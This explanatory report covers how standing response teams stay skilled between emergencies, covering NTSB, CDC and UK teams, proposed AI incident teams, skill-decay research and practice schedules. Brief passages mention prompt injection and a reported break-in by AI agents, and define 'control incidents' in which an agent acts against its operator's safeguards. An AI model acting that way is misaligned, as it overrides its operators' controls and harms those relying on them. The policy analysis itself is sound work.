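# Keeping standing response teams skilled and useful between emergencies

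## What standing response teams are and why the time between emergencies matters

A standing response team is a group of specialists whom a public body employs year-round so it can send them to emergencies at short notice. Some investigate plane crashes, and others trace disease outbreaks. A few governments have begun to consider teams that would work out why an AI system had caused damage. Large emergencies of these kinds are rare, so members spend most of their working time on other tasks, which someone has to choose.

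After a major airline crash, an engine specialist at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is travelling within hours. The specialist spends long days with the wreckage alongside engineers from the engine maker and the airline, and reports to the whole team each evening. In a week without a major crash, the specialist is at a desk, finishing the factual report on last year's crash, examining a cracked part from a light aircraft, or going through a manufacturer's objections to a draft.

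The airline crash is a major case, meaning an emergency large enough to take a whole duty crew off its other work. The duty crew is the part of the team that is on call in a given period and leaves first. The light aircraft is a small case, a minor event of the same kind that one or a few people investigate. A quiet period is a time when a team has no major emergency, and the team's steady workload is the planned work it does then.

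Quiet periods cause two problems. Team members lose skills they do not practise, which is called skill decay. The team also becomes harder to fund, because it costs its full budget even in a year when it responds to nothing, and it has little to show the people who vote on that budget. They may cut the budget, or lend the team's staff to busier offices that are slow to return them.

Rehearsals keep people in practice but produce nothing that outsiders would want, while a long research project produces a publication but may not make its author any better at running an accident site. A planner would like work that does some of each, and that is interruptible, meaning that staff can drop it at once for an emergency and easily resume it later.

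Teams in fast-changing fields also face obsolescence, in which knowledge loses its value because the subject has changed, even if nobody has forgotten anything. A crash investigator's knowledge of a type of jet engine stays useful for decades because airlines keep flying it, but an AI specialist's knowledge of one model's failures may be of little use a few releases later.

### Three teams with a long record

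Congress created the NTSB in 1967, and it has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Its roughly 400 staff investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, well over a thousand a year and nearly all of them small, along with serious accidents on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea.

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) began in 1951, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) feared biological attack during the Korean War and had few epidemiologists to send out. Officers serve for two years and learn by doing the work under supervision. A typical class has had about fifty to eighty officers. The best-known part of the job is the Epi-Aid, a short field investigation that the CDC carries out at the request of a health authority.

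The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (UK-PHRST) is much younger and smaller. The British government launched it in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, as a partnership between its public health agency and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Its core specialists, dozens at most and backed by reservists, go to outbreaks in lower-income countries that ask for help and do research between deployments.

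### Who might do this for AI

As of December 2026, four bodies seem like the obvious places for an AI response team. Only one has described itself as a response team, and none has publicly described an on-call crew like the NTSB's for AI emergencies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government directorate that studies what advanced AI can do and tests ways of reducing the risks. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release since its creation in November 2023. But it has no legal power to make companies share those models and depends on their goodwill, whereas an NTSB investigator can examine wreckage without the airline's permission. That difference would matter a good deal in an emergency.

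Britain does not yet seem to have a standing response team for AI incidents. In a press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were still looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It expected a major incident to move faster and spread wider than those governments are designed for, and wrote that meeting it "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also promised amendments to a pending cyber security bill. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) quoted Narayan as saying he wants companies to report serious incidents and near misses, and wants serious incidents "properly reviewed". Such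 a requirement would give a future team a stream of small cases.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official page lists voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities, help with standards, coordination with other agencies, and representation abroad. The page does not list incident response or a headcount.

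CAISI's funding gives a rough idea of its size. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gave an operating budget of $15 million and considered it too small for CAISI's tasks. The two figures may not cover the same things. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, $10 million would pay for forty people and no computing, so a duty crew of eight would take a fifth of the centre's staff. Leadership is thin too. The centre's director lost the job within days in April 2026, the successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

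The EU AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office, and it can demand information afterwards. This is close to what a surveillance unit does, but the Office's published structure has no unit whose job is to go out and respond.

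Of the four, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) comes closest to a standing AI crew. It is based at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which founded the first computer emergency response team. AISIRT started in August 2023 and was fully operational that October. It looks for vulnerabilities in AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, and it also responds to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* covered a 2024 talk by two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill. They described the team as a lead who can explain technical matters to the people affected, system administrators, network engineers, machine-learning practitioners, threat researchers, and other specialists as needed. They gave no staff number, and "as needed" suggests that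 part of the team has other jobs. McIlvenny also estimated that at least 20% of the structure would have to change, an early sign that an AI team's arrangements go out of date quickly.

### What Washington has asked for

The US government's main request on the subject is in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides of a NIST workshop held on 14 May 2026, quotes it. The plan calls for building AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine" for both the public and private sectors. It gives NIST, including CAISI, the task of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that AI is covered by standards, response frameworks and response teams' technical equipment, such as fly-away kits, the sets of tools that teams keep packed and take with them. The passage adds AI to the duties of existing teams and does not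 call for new ones.

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the system will read. The second is harm caused by the use or failure of an AI system, such as when a criminal uses one to help make a weapon or one malfunctions in a hospital or a power grid. NIST planned a workstream for each category. It would update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

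In their abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the speakers disagreed about how new AI incident response is. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that it applies the familiar planning cycle to new assets and new ways of failing. James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike thought older methods did not suit AI infrastructure, which is short-lived and often keeps no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security firm, said the usual phases still apply, but each has a specific weak point that AI agents make worse.

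That disagreement affects how a team should spend much of its year. If Saul is right, AI responders can stay in practice by handling ordinary computer break-ins, which are plentiful, but if Perry is right, that practice will leave gaps in the skills they need for the hardest parts of an AI case. Another abstract, by Violet Turri of the Software Engineering Institute, pointed out that AI incident records contain little about the systems involved compared with aviation's and rely on second-hand accounts, so a new team would not inherit anything like the NTSB's files.

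Two presidential documents followed in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's executive order of 2 June, deals mostly with cyber defence. It orders a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. It also widens a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but it does not set up an AI incident team.

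The second is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which formally defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss in AI systems, whether caused by accident or attack. The published text doesn't use the term again or assign the work to anyone, but the memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may do so. The memorandum also directed the federal personnel office to begin setting up, within 120 days, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government.

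The agencies that would have to do this work are poorly placed to do it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government, noted that the order gives NIST only a consulting role and that the memorandum does not mention NIST's parent department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs cyber defence for most civilian agencies, had lost about a third of its staff in a year. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that by November CISA was also absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents, but Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) found no new rule on who must report or when.

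The most practical federal guidance so far came in October 2026, three months after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become one. It recommends running drills and notifying the government, and is written with companies' own responders in mind.

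*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, maps where AI security expertise sits. The report comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and two partner organisations. It finds that the federal government has some capable teams, but that they are often small and overextended and lack the range of disciplines needed in a crisis that spans several fields. Most of the expertise is outside government, and federal hiring typically takes months. The report's proposals include contracts that the government can activate at once and a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearances.

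A reserve's one real advantage over a standing team is that its members work on current models in their ordinary jobs, so their skills are less likely to become outdated. But those jobs don't give them practice in responding together, and someone already in government has to notice the emergency, call them in and direct them. There is therefore still a case for a small permanent core. An overextended core has no quiet periods, so part of planning is protecting time for training.

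### What can fill a quiet period

Established teams rely mainly on three kinds of steady work: small cases, surveillance, and studies. Small cases are the NTSB's main steady work, and they use the same methods as major cases on events that matter to fewer people. EIS officers do a great deal of surveillance, which in public health means continuously collecting and analyzing data on disease so that officials notice problems early. Studies include UK-PHRST's research and the NTSB's safety studies, which examine many events to find a shared hazard, while an ordinary investigation looks for the cause of one event.

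The fourth option is exercises, which rehearse an emergency at a table or in the field. Teams that almost never get a real call rely mainly on them. Exercises don't directly benefit people outside the team, but they can double as a readiness check, which is a test or record that shows whether the team could respond well today. Small cases, surveillance and studies seldom show a manager this as directly.

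## How often members meet a real emergency and how fast skills fade

How much practice a team has to arrange depends on how many real emergencies each member works on and how fast unused skills fade. A planner can estimate the number of emergencies with simple arithmetic, but the rate of fading is harder to estimate. Psychologists have studied fading for more than a century, but mostly in skills very different from an investigator's.

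### Real cases per person

If L major cases come in each year and R duty crews take equal turns on call, each crew can expect an average of L/R cases a year, or L × T/R in T years. Emergencies don't arrive at even intervals, so a crew that averages one case a year will have some years with two or three and some with none.

The chance of a year with no cases can be calculated if cases arrive independently, meaning that one case makes the next neither more nor less likely. If we divide the period into many short slices, such as hours, each slice has a tiny chance of a case for this crew, and those chances add up to LT/R. The chance that the crew gets no case is the product of the chances that each slice is empty. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches e^(−LT/R), where e is about 2.718.

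An invented AI incident team has 24 responders in three crews of eight and averages three major cases a year, each occupying one crew for six weeks. Three is a guess, since there is no reliable count of AI incidents serious enough to need such a team. Each crew averages one major case a year, which gives it a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of getting none, the same chance of getting exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. Over two years, the chance of none falls to 14%. Each year there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three crews gets no major case, which would leave eight or more people without any work on a major emergency that year.

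A rota that always gives the next case to the crew that has waited longest helps a little, cutting a given crew's chance of a year without a case from 37% to 22%. However, the crew at the head of the queue then has to stay packed and reachable until a case comes, which could take months. Two crews of twelve would also bring the chance down to 22%, but everyone would then be on call for half the year.

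Robert Sumwalt, who served on the NTSB from 2006 to 2021 and chaired it from 2017, wrote in a column published by Informa Markets that he had gone out on 36 launches in those 15 years. That is 2.4 a year, and at that rate the chance of a year with no launches is 9%. Each duty period ran from 5 pm on Monday to 5 pm the following Monday.

Sumwalt's count is at best a rough guide to how many accidents an investigator attends. Board members brief the press and meet families and officials, while an experienced investigator-in-charge runs the investigation. Board members also go to accidents of every kind (Sumwalt mentions a limousine, a ferry, a subway train and a hot-air balloon), whereas an engine specialist goes only where there is an engine to examine. A specialist's count also depends on how many colleagues in that speciality share the duty. Even so, 2.4 a year is more than twice what a member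 of the invented AI team could expect.

It is hard to establish whether one or two real cases a year are enough to keep investigators' skills sharp, but ambulance services have counted cases and outcomes. In *Paramedic exposure to out of hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation* (2016), Dyson and colleagues linked the employment records of 4,151 paramedics in the Australian state of Victoria to a register of 48,291 cardiac arrests between 2003 and 2012. The median paramedic treated two a year, and 11% treated none. They then counted how many resuscitations each paramedic had attended in the three years before each case.

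Patients did better when their paramedics had handled more cases. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Advanced Technology Clinical Simulation Manikins* gives the comparison group as paramedics with six or fewer cases in three years. Compared with their patients, patients of paramedics with seven to eleven cases had 26% higher odds of leaving hospital alive, and patients of those with more than 17 had 50% higher odds. Years in the job made no difference. A crew in the hypothetical AI team would have about a 3% chance of reaching seven major cases in three years.

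The Victorian data are harder to interpret because paramedics with more past cases were also less likely to attempt resuscitation. If they were better at recognising hopeless cases and did not treat them, survival among the patients they did treat would rise even if they were no better at resuscitation than anyone else. *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume Is a Predictor of Return of Spontaneous Circulation*, a study from North Carolina, is consistent with Dyson's. Patients were more likely to regain a pulse if their paramedic had treated at least 15 cardiac arrests in five years, an average of three a year. Neither study could randomly assign paramedics to busy or quiet areas, so they support the idea that recent cases matter but do not show how much.

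### The chance that every crew is already out

The same assumptions give the risk that a new case comes in when nobody is free to take it. The usual tool is the Erlang loss formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges with a limited number of lines. Crews take the place of lines here. Multiply the cases per year by the average length of a case in years to get the load, a. For the invented team a is 3 × 6/52, or about 0.35, which would be the average number of crews away at once if the team never had to turn a case down. With three crews, the share of new cases that find all of them busy is

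(a³/6) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6)

which comes to 0.0069 ÷ 1.413, or about 0.5%. At three cases a year, that would happen about once in 70 years.

The formula uses only the average length of a case, so it doesn't matter if one lasts two weeks and another ten. It also counts every crew that isn't on a case as available. If leave, illness or exhaustion always keeps one of the three crews at home, the figure rises from 0.5% to 4.3%. If all three are available but cases average twelve weeks instead of six, it rises to 2.8%.

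The weakest assumption is that cases are independent. An air crash in Ohio rarely makes one in Texas more likely. AI incidents will probably come in clusters, because many organisations run the same model, so a fault that harms one of them can harm others in the same week, and attackers copy methods that have worked. Suppose the team still gets three cases a year on average, but they always come in pairs on the same day. Then about 5% of cases would arrive when no crew was free, or about 8% if every case lasted exactly six weeks. Those rates are at least ten times the formula's answer, with the same total workload.

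Clustering of emergencies also leaves more crews without practice. If quiet years average one major case, busy years average five, and the two are equally common, the long-run average is still three. But each crew has a 72% chance of getting no major case in a quiet year, and a 45% chance across all years, compared with 37% if every year averaged three. A planner who works from the long-run average will therefore overestimate how ready the team is after a calm spell and how well it will cope in a bad month.

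### What the reviews of skill decay found

Researchers usually measure skill decay by training people, testing them, and testing them again after a period without further training. To combine results from tests with different scales, they express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. After a loss of one standard deviation, an average performer would score at the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group.

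The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, combined 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel's 2023 doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, discusses their results in detail. People lost almost no skill within a day, but more than 1.25 standard deviations after a year or more. Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed, and performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

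Those results are weaker than they look. Half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was also smaller after one to three months (0.65 standard deviations) than after one to two weeks (1.5). People don't remember more as time passes, so the likely reason is that the studies with short gaps used different tasks from the studies with longer ones. Some asked people to memorise nonsense syllables.

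Tatel tested this by redoing the analysis on research up to 1998, keeping only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with about 1.0 in the mixed set that Arthur and colleagues used. Much of the early forgetting in the older review was therefore probably forgetting of memorised material, which matters for a team whose job is mostly mental.

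*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version that Tatel wrote with the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, draws on 1,344 measurements from 457 reports. It covers movement skills only, such as typing, golf putting, surgery and handling military equipment. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed. It also fell by 0.06 on tests that scored both together, most of them medical. Without use, people lost half of what training had given them after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined scores. The thesis gives the share of the training gain that remains at each point:

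| Time without use | Accuracy | Speed | Both scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |

The bottom row is less reliable than the top one because only 29 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis were longer than six months, and only 14 were longer than a year. The figures are also averages over studies that differed a great deal, even at the same gap. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from workplace-style training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear straight-line relation to time. None of its gaps was longer than 180 days. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel wrote that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill survives a period of disuse.

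Skill losses in emergency work are probably larger than the table shows. Tatel found that people did better after the gap than before it in 378 of 1,352 measurements. Most of those gaps were a week or less, but 122 were longer, and people don't usually get better at something without practicing it. One explanation is that people relearn during a test made up of several tries, so the average score hides a poor first try, and a responder at a real incident is often on the first try.

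In 1906 the psychologist Edgar Swift reported learning to type over 50 days, stopping for more than two years and then retraining over 11 days. His contemporaries also found that lapsed skills came back much faster than they were first learned. When people had even a few chances to perform during the gap, sometimes only an earlier test, their accuracy fell more slowly. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08, though Tatel found no clear effect on speed.

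In Tatel's data, people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel suggests this is because hard tasks take more effort to learn. It could equally be because the simple tasks were mostly artificial laboratory ones, which people have little reason to care about. The data can't separate the two explanations.

### Resuscitation at different intervals

The reviews describe what happens when people stop practicing. Planners also need to know how often people must practice to keep a skill. The most direct evidence on this is for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is short, physical and easy to score with a sensor in a manikin.

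In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills (2019)*, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, people made up to three two-minute attempts with live feedback and coaching. After a year the researchers tested all 167 against a standard that required at least 90% of chest compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest rising fully in between.

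Of those who practised monthly, 58% met the standard, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% yearly. Monthly practice was clearly better than any other schedule, but it still left two in five people below the standard. The monthly group also had far more practice in total, so the trial doesn't show whether the shorter gaps or the extra sessions made the difference. That hardly matters for choosing a schedule, since practising more often means both shorter gaps and more sessions.

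Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between three-monthly and six-monthly practice and suggested that six months may be enough. This conflicts with Anderson less than it appears to, because the three-month and six-month groups in Anderson's trial also had similar results. The jump there came with monthly practice, for which Silva and colleagues give no result. The two studies also measured performance differently. Silva and colleagues reported average performance, which rose from 86% to about 95%, while Anderson counted how many individuals passed a demanding test. Anderson's measure is more useful to a team leader who has to send a particular person.

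*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* reviewed studies of retraining in CPR for children and found no agreed interval, although most studies held sessions at least monthly. Sessions as short as two minutes a month seemed to help. Frequent retraining led to high dropout in some cases, a risk for managers to consider before adding a monthly drill for every skill.

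### Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand

CPR involves almost no diagnosis. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the most useful study for jobs where people have to work out what is wrong. It put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours each, with 623 in the past year. They flew regularly but lacked practice at the tasks the automation normally handled.

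The 16 pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills but had lost the habit of keeping track of where they were and what came next. On arrival and approach, they held course, speed and height about as well without the autopilot as with it, apart from some rustiness, even though only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. None still practised navigating by the older radio beacons. Nearly all could tune the equipment, but seven misjudged where the missed approach point was, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the whole sequence without an error.

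Casner and colleagues also made the instruments fail in three ways without warning. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 then checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight of them set it off four times or more. The pilots usually noticed the anomaly but had more trouble testing it against a second source and acting on the result. Those steps are a large part of what an incident responder does with a suspicious log, which makes these results the closest in the skill-decay literature to an investigator's problem.

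The pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. If so, running the same tabletop scenario each spring would do little to prepare a team for something new.

The study had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested these pilots when they were freshly trained, so their poor performance is the only evidence of decay. The result is consistent with an older experiment described in the same article. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their mental arithmetic, recall of procedures and recognition of abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference. A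 pilot can fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter also asked Casner's pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation can't prove that inattention caused the skill to fade, but it fits the idea that people keep a skill by closely following a machine's work and lose it when they stop paying attention. AI responders who hand their log analysis to AI agents are in the same position as these pilots.

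### Does this apply to investigators?

Much of this research applies only indirectly to response teams. Tatel counted something as a skill only if it involved physical movement, so the review excluded decisions such as which of three explanations to pursue. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions (2020)*, a review by Vlasblom and colleagues, looked for newer research on jobs where mistakes endanger people. Of the 40 studies they found, 39 were medical and one was about aviation. They concluded that evidence on complex skills was limited, especially outside medicine, and that nobody had settled the best interval for refresher training.

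The closest research on actual investigators is about people who interview children after suspected abuse. These interviewers should ask open questions and avoid leading the child, which is easy to understand but hard to keep doing. Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (2002), in *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews*, followed eight experienced investigators who were receiving regular supervision and prompt feedback. They matched 37 interviews from that period with 37 that the same people did straight after the supervision ended.

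This isolates the effect of feedback, because the investigators kept interviewing throughout and lost only the comments on their work. *Evaluation of Interviewer Practice*, from COSLA, the body that represents Scotland's councils, reports that repeated experiments on this interview method have shown the harm of letting supervision lapse and the benefit of continuing it. The National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Ongoing Supervision, Continued Training, and Peer Review of Child Forensic Interviewers* (2022) describes a related trial in which 46 police officers who had already been trained received a refresher through expert supervision, peer groups or computer exercises. Their interviews improved afterwards. Because all three groups got a refresher, the comparison is with their own earlier interviews, and some of the gain could have another cause.

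Planners can't rely on repetition alone, since the interviewers' skills slipped even though they were conducting real interviews all the time. They needed someone to review their work and point out where it fell short. CPR manikins give that feedback automatically, but a crashed AI system doesn't. A responder who settles on the wrong cause may never find out, particularly if the company restores service and everyone moves on.

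Nobody yet knows how fast judgement fades, if that means the ability to choose which explanation to test and what evidence would rule it out. It may hold up well, since investigators use some of it every time they read a colleague's draft. It may also fade like the pilots' diagnosis, which had weakened in people who flew more than 600 hours a year. A team could find out cheaply by giving its members sealed files from closed cases at different times since their last real one, and scoring how soon they reach the known cause and how many false leads they follow. Until somebody does that, it seems safer to plan as if judgement fades like diagnosis.

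### Practice intervals

By Tatel's figures, a team willing to lose about a third of what it gained from training can wait about three months between practices for work that has to be accurate, and about six months for work that mainly has to be fast. A third is too much to lose for a few skills where the team gets only one attempt, and the CPR trial supports practising those monthly.

The rates for physical skills probably understate how fast an AI team's hands-on skills fade. The team works at a keyboard, and its work consists largely of remembering the right steps in the right order, which is closer to the pilots' navigation than to their handling of the controls. We have no decay curve for diagnosis. Four months without flying seriously degraded pilots' skills in the 1971 experiment, so three months without practice is a reasonable upper limit. The last column's figures come from the invented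 team, whose crews each expect one major case a year.

| Type of skill | Example in an AI team | Longest gap between practices | Chance of no major case in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short drills that must succeed first time | Copying a running system's memory before somebody restarts it | 1 month | 92% |
| Careful technical procedures | Rebuilding a timeline from incomplete logs | 3 months | 78% |
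| Diagnosis | Telling a model's own failure from an intruder's work | 3 months, with an unfamiliar fault each time | 78% |
| Fast routines | Assembling the crew and setting up its equipment | 6 months | 61% |
| Interviewing and judgement | Questioning the engineers who ran the system | Monthly feedback on real work | 92% |

The intervals for drills and technical procedures have the most research behind them, though that research comes from other trades. The monthly interval for interviewing and judgement is a guess, because the research supports continuing feedback but doesn't establish how often it is needed. All the intervals account for forgetting but not obsolescence, so a responder could follow the whole table and still be practising on a model that is no longer in use.

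The right-hand column shows that a team can get little of its practice from emergencies. A responder would need about nine major cases a year to have only a one-in-ten chance of going three months without one, and a team of three crews would need 28. Even at Sumwalt's rate, more than half of three-month stretches would pass without a launch. Small cases and exercises therefore have to supply nearly all the practice. A team short of time would do best to start with diagnosis, because that skill fades quickly and routine work may not maintain it.

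It also makes sense to count the gap from the last time each person used a skill, not from a fixed date. A crew that has just spent six weeks on a major case can skip its next drills, and the crew that has waited longest should go first. The record has to be per person because eight people on the same case do different jobs, and someone who spent those weeks rebuilding timelines may not have questioned any engineers.

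## Working small cases: how the NTSB keeps its investigators in practice

Small cases can supply most of the practice that rare emergencies don't, if a team has enough of them, and the NTSB always does. Federal law requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, including any flight on which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. If a private pilot runs off a grass strip and crumples a wing, someone at the NTSB must work out the probable cause and publish a report.

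In 2025 the agency issued 1,436 investigation reports, 18% more than in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The politically appointed Board adopted 18 of them. Staff issued the other 1,418 under delegated authority, which lets a senior official approve routine reports on the Board's behalf. Aviation accounted for 1,357 of the total. Investigators also made 242 domestic launches, the agency's term for trips to the scene, 166 of them in aviation. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports a total workforce of 416 in September 2025, down from 445 in the previous fiscal year.

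Major cases are a tiny part of the NTSB's work. Its researchers write a short background briefing when a Board member is sent to an accident, and they wrote 11 in 2025. That fits Robert Sumwalt's count of launches, since five members at 2.4 each would make 12 a year. Those 11 launches were about 5% of the year's total and less than 1% of the 1,300 or more domestic cases the agency opens annually.

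Most of the small cases go to regional investigators, who live around the country. NTSB slides posted by the private-jet company Volato (2023) list 55 of them in an aviation office of 113, along with 54 headquarters specialists and four support staff. If these 55 people had written all 1,350 aviation reports that staff issued in 2025, each would have written about 25, or one every two weeks. The staffing figure is two years older than the reports, and headquarters staff probably wrote some of them. But the longest gap between cases that seems safe for diagnosis is three months, so the error hardly matters.

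### One light aircraft, from phone call to report

Suppose a flight school's single-engine trainer loses power soon after take-off and comes down in a field. One wing breaks, and the instructor breaks a leg. The school must notify the NTSB immediately. The Response Operations Center, which works around the clock and also calls out the duty crew for an airline crash, receives the message and passes the case to regional staff.

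In most small cases, nobody from the NTSB travels to the accident site. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, photographs the wreckage and talks to the people involved, while the NTSB investigator works by phone and email.

If the investigator does travel, the visit lasts a day or two and focuses on evidence that will soon disappear. The investigator checks whether the control cables are still connected, takes a fuel sample, examines the propeller for signs that the engine was turning on impact, and interviews the instructor and any witnesses. The remaining work is slower. A salvage company can move the wreckage to storage, where the investigator and an engineer from the engine maker take the engine apart some weeks later. Maintenance records, weather data and the pilot's written account come in by post or email.

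Investigators send parts that need closer study to the NTSB's laboratories in Washington. In 2025 the laboratories completed 210 reports on materials, such as broken metal, 529 readouts of recorders and other electronic devices, 203 medical reports, and 61 reports and animations on how vehicles moved. Small training aircraft rarely carry the crash-proof recorders that airliners do, so the device read out after a crash is more likely to be a GPS unit or a phone.

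Finally the investigator writes up the facts, analyses them and proposes a probable cause, and the head of the aviation office can issue the report without a Board vote. Some useful results come before the report. After a fuel pump failed at Gainesville, Texas, and a single-engine plane lost all power, a safety inspector asked the flight school to check its other planes. Three of the first four had contamination in the same fuel system. The NTSB uses the term "safety action" for a change that follows from its work without a formal recommendation. It recorded 320 of them in aviation in 2025. Small cases therefore give the agency results to show legislators in a year without a major crash.

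A major airliner case begins with the same phone call but soon grows much larger. According to the NTSB manual for such cases, an investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties. A party is an organisation, such as the airline, the manufacturer or a union, that the NTSB invites to contribute technical help. The trade publication AIN (2007) reports that parties can send only their own employees, must keep lawyers, press officers and insurers out of the meetings, and must pay their own costs. They usually first meet at a hotel, school or conference centre near the site, which the NTSB picks within hours.

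The NTSB divides these people into groups, each under an agency specialist called the group chairman. The chairman leads the group's technical work, writes a factual report for the public file, and then writes an analysis for the draft accident report. An investigator-in-charge directs the group chairmen.

| Step | Light-aircraft case | Major airliner case | Does the small case give practice for the major one? |
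|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Operations centre passes it to a region | Operations centre calls out the duty crew | Yes, for the centre's staff |
| Decision to travel | Often nobody goes | A crew leaves within hours | Only when somebody travels |
| Evidence at the scene | One investigator covers everything | Each group covers one speciality | Yes, for methods; no, for coordination |
| Parties | One or two, mostly engineers | Up to a dozen, some facing large lawsuits | A little |
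| Laboratory work | Same laboratories, fewer items | Same laboratories, with many items at once | Yes |
| Writing facts and analysis | One author for the whole report | Each group chairman writes a part | Yes |
| Public hearing | Almost never | Sometimes, with witnesses under oath | No |
| Final decision | Office head signs | Board votes, usually in public | No |

The skills that small cases don't exercise mostly involve working with other people. In 2025 the aviation office held one investigative hearing, and the Board adopted seven of the office's 1,357 reports. An investigator could close 25 small cases a year for a decade without questioning a witness under oath or defending a draft in front of the Board.

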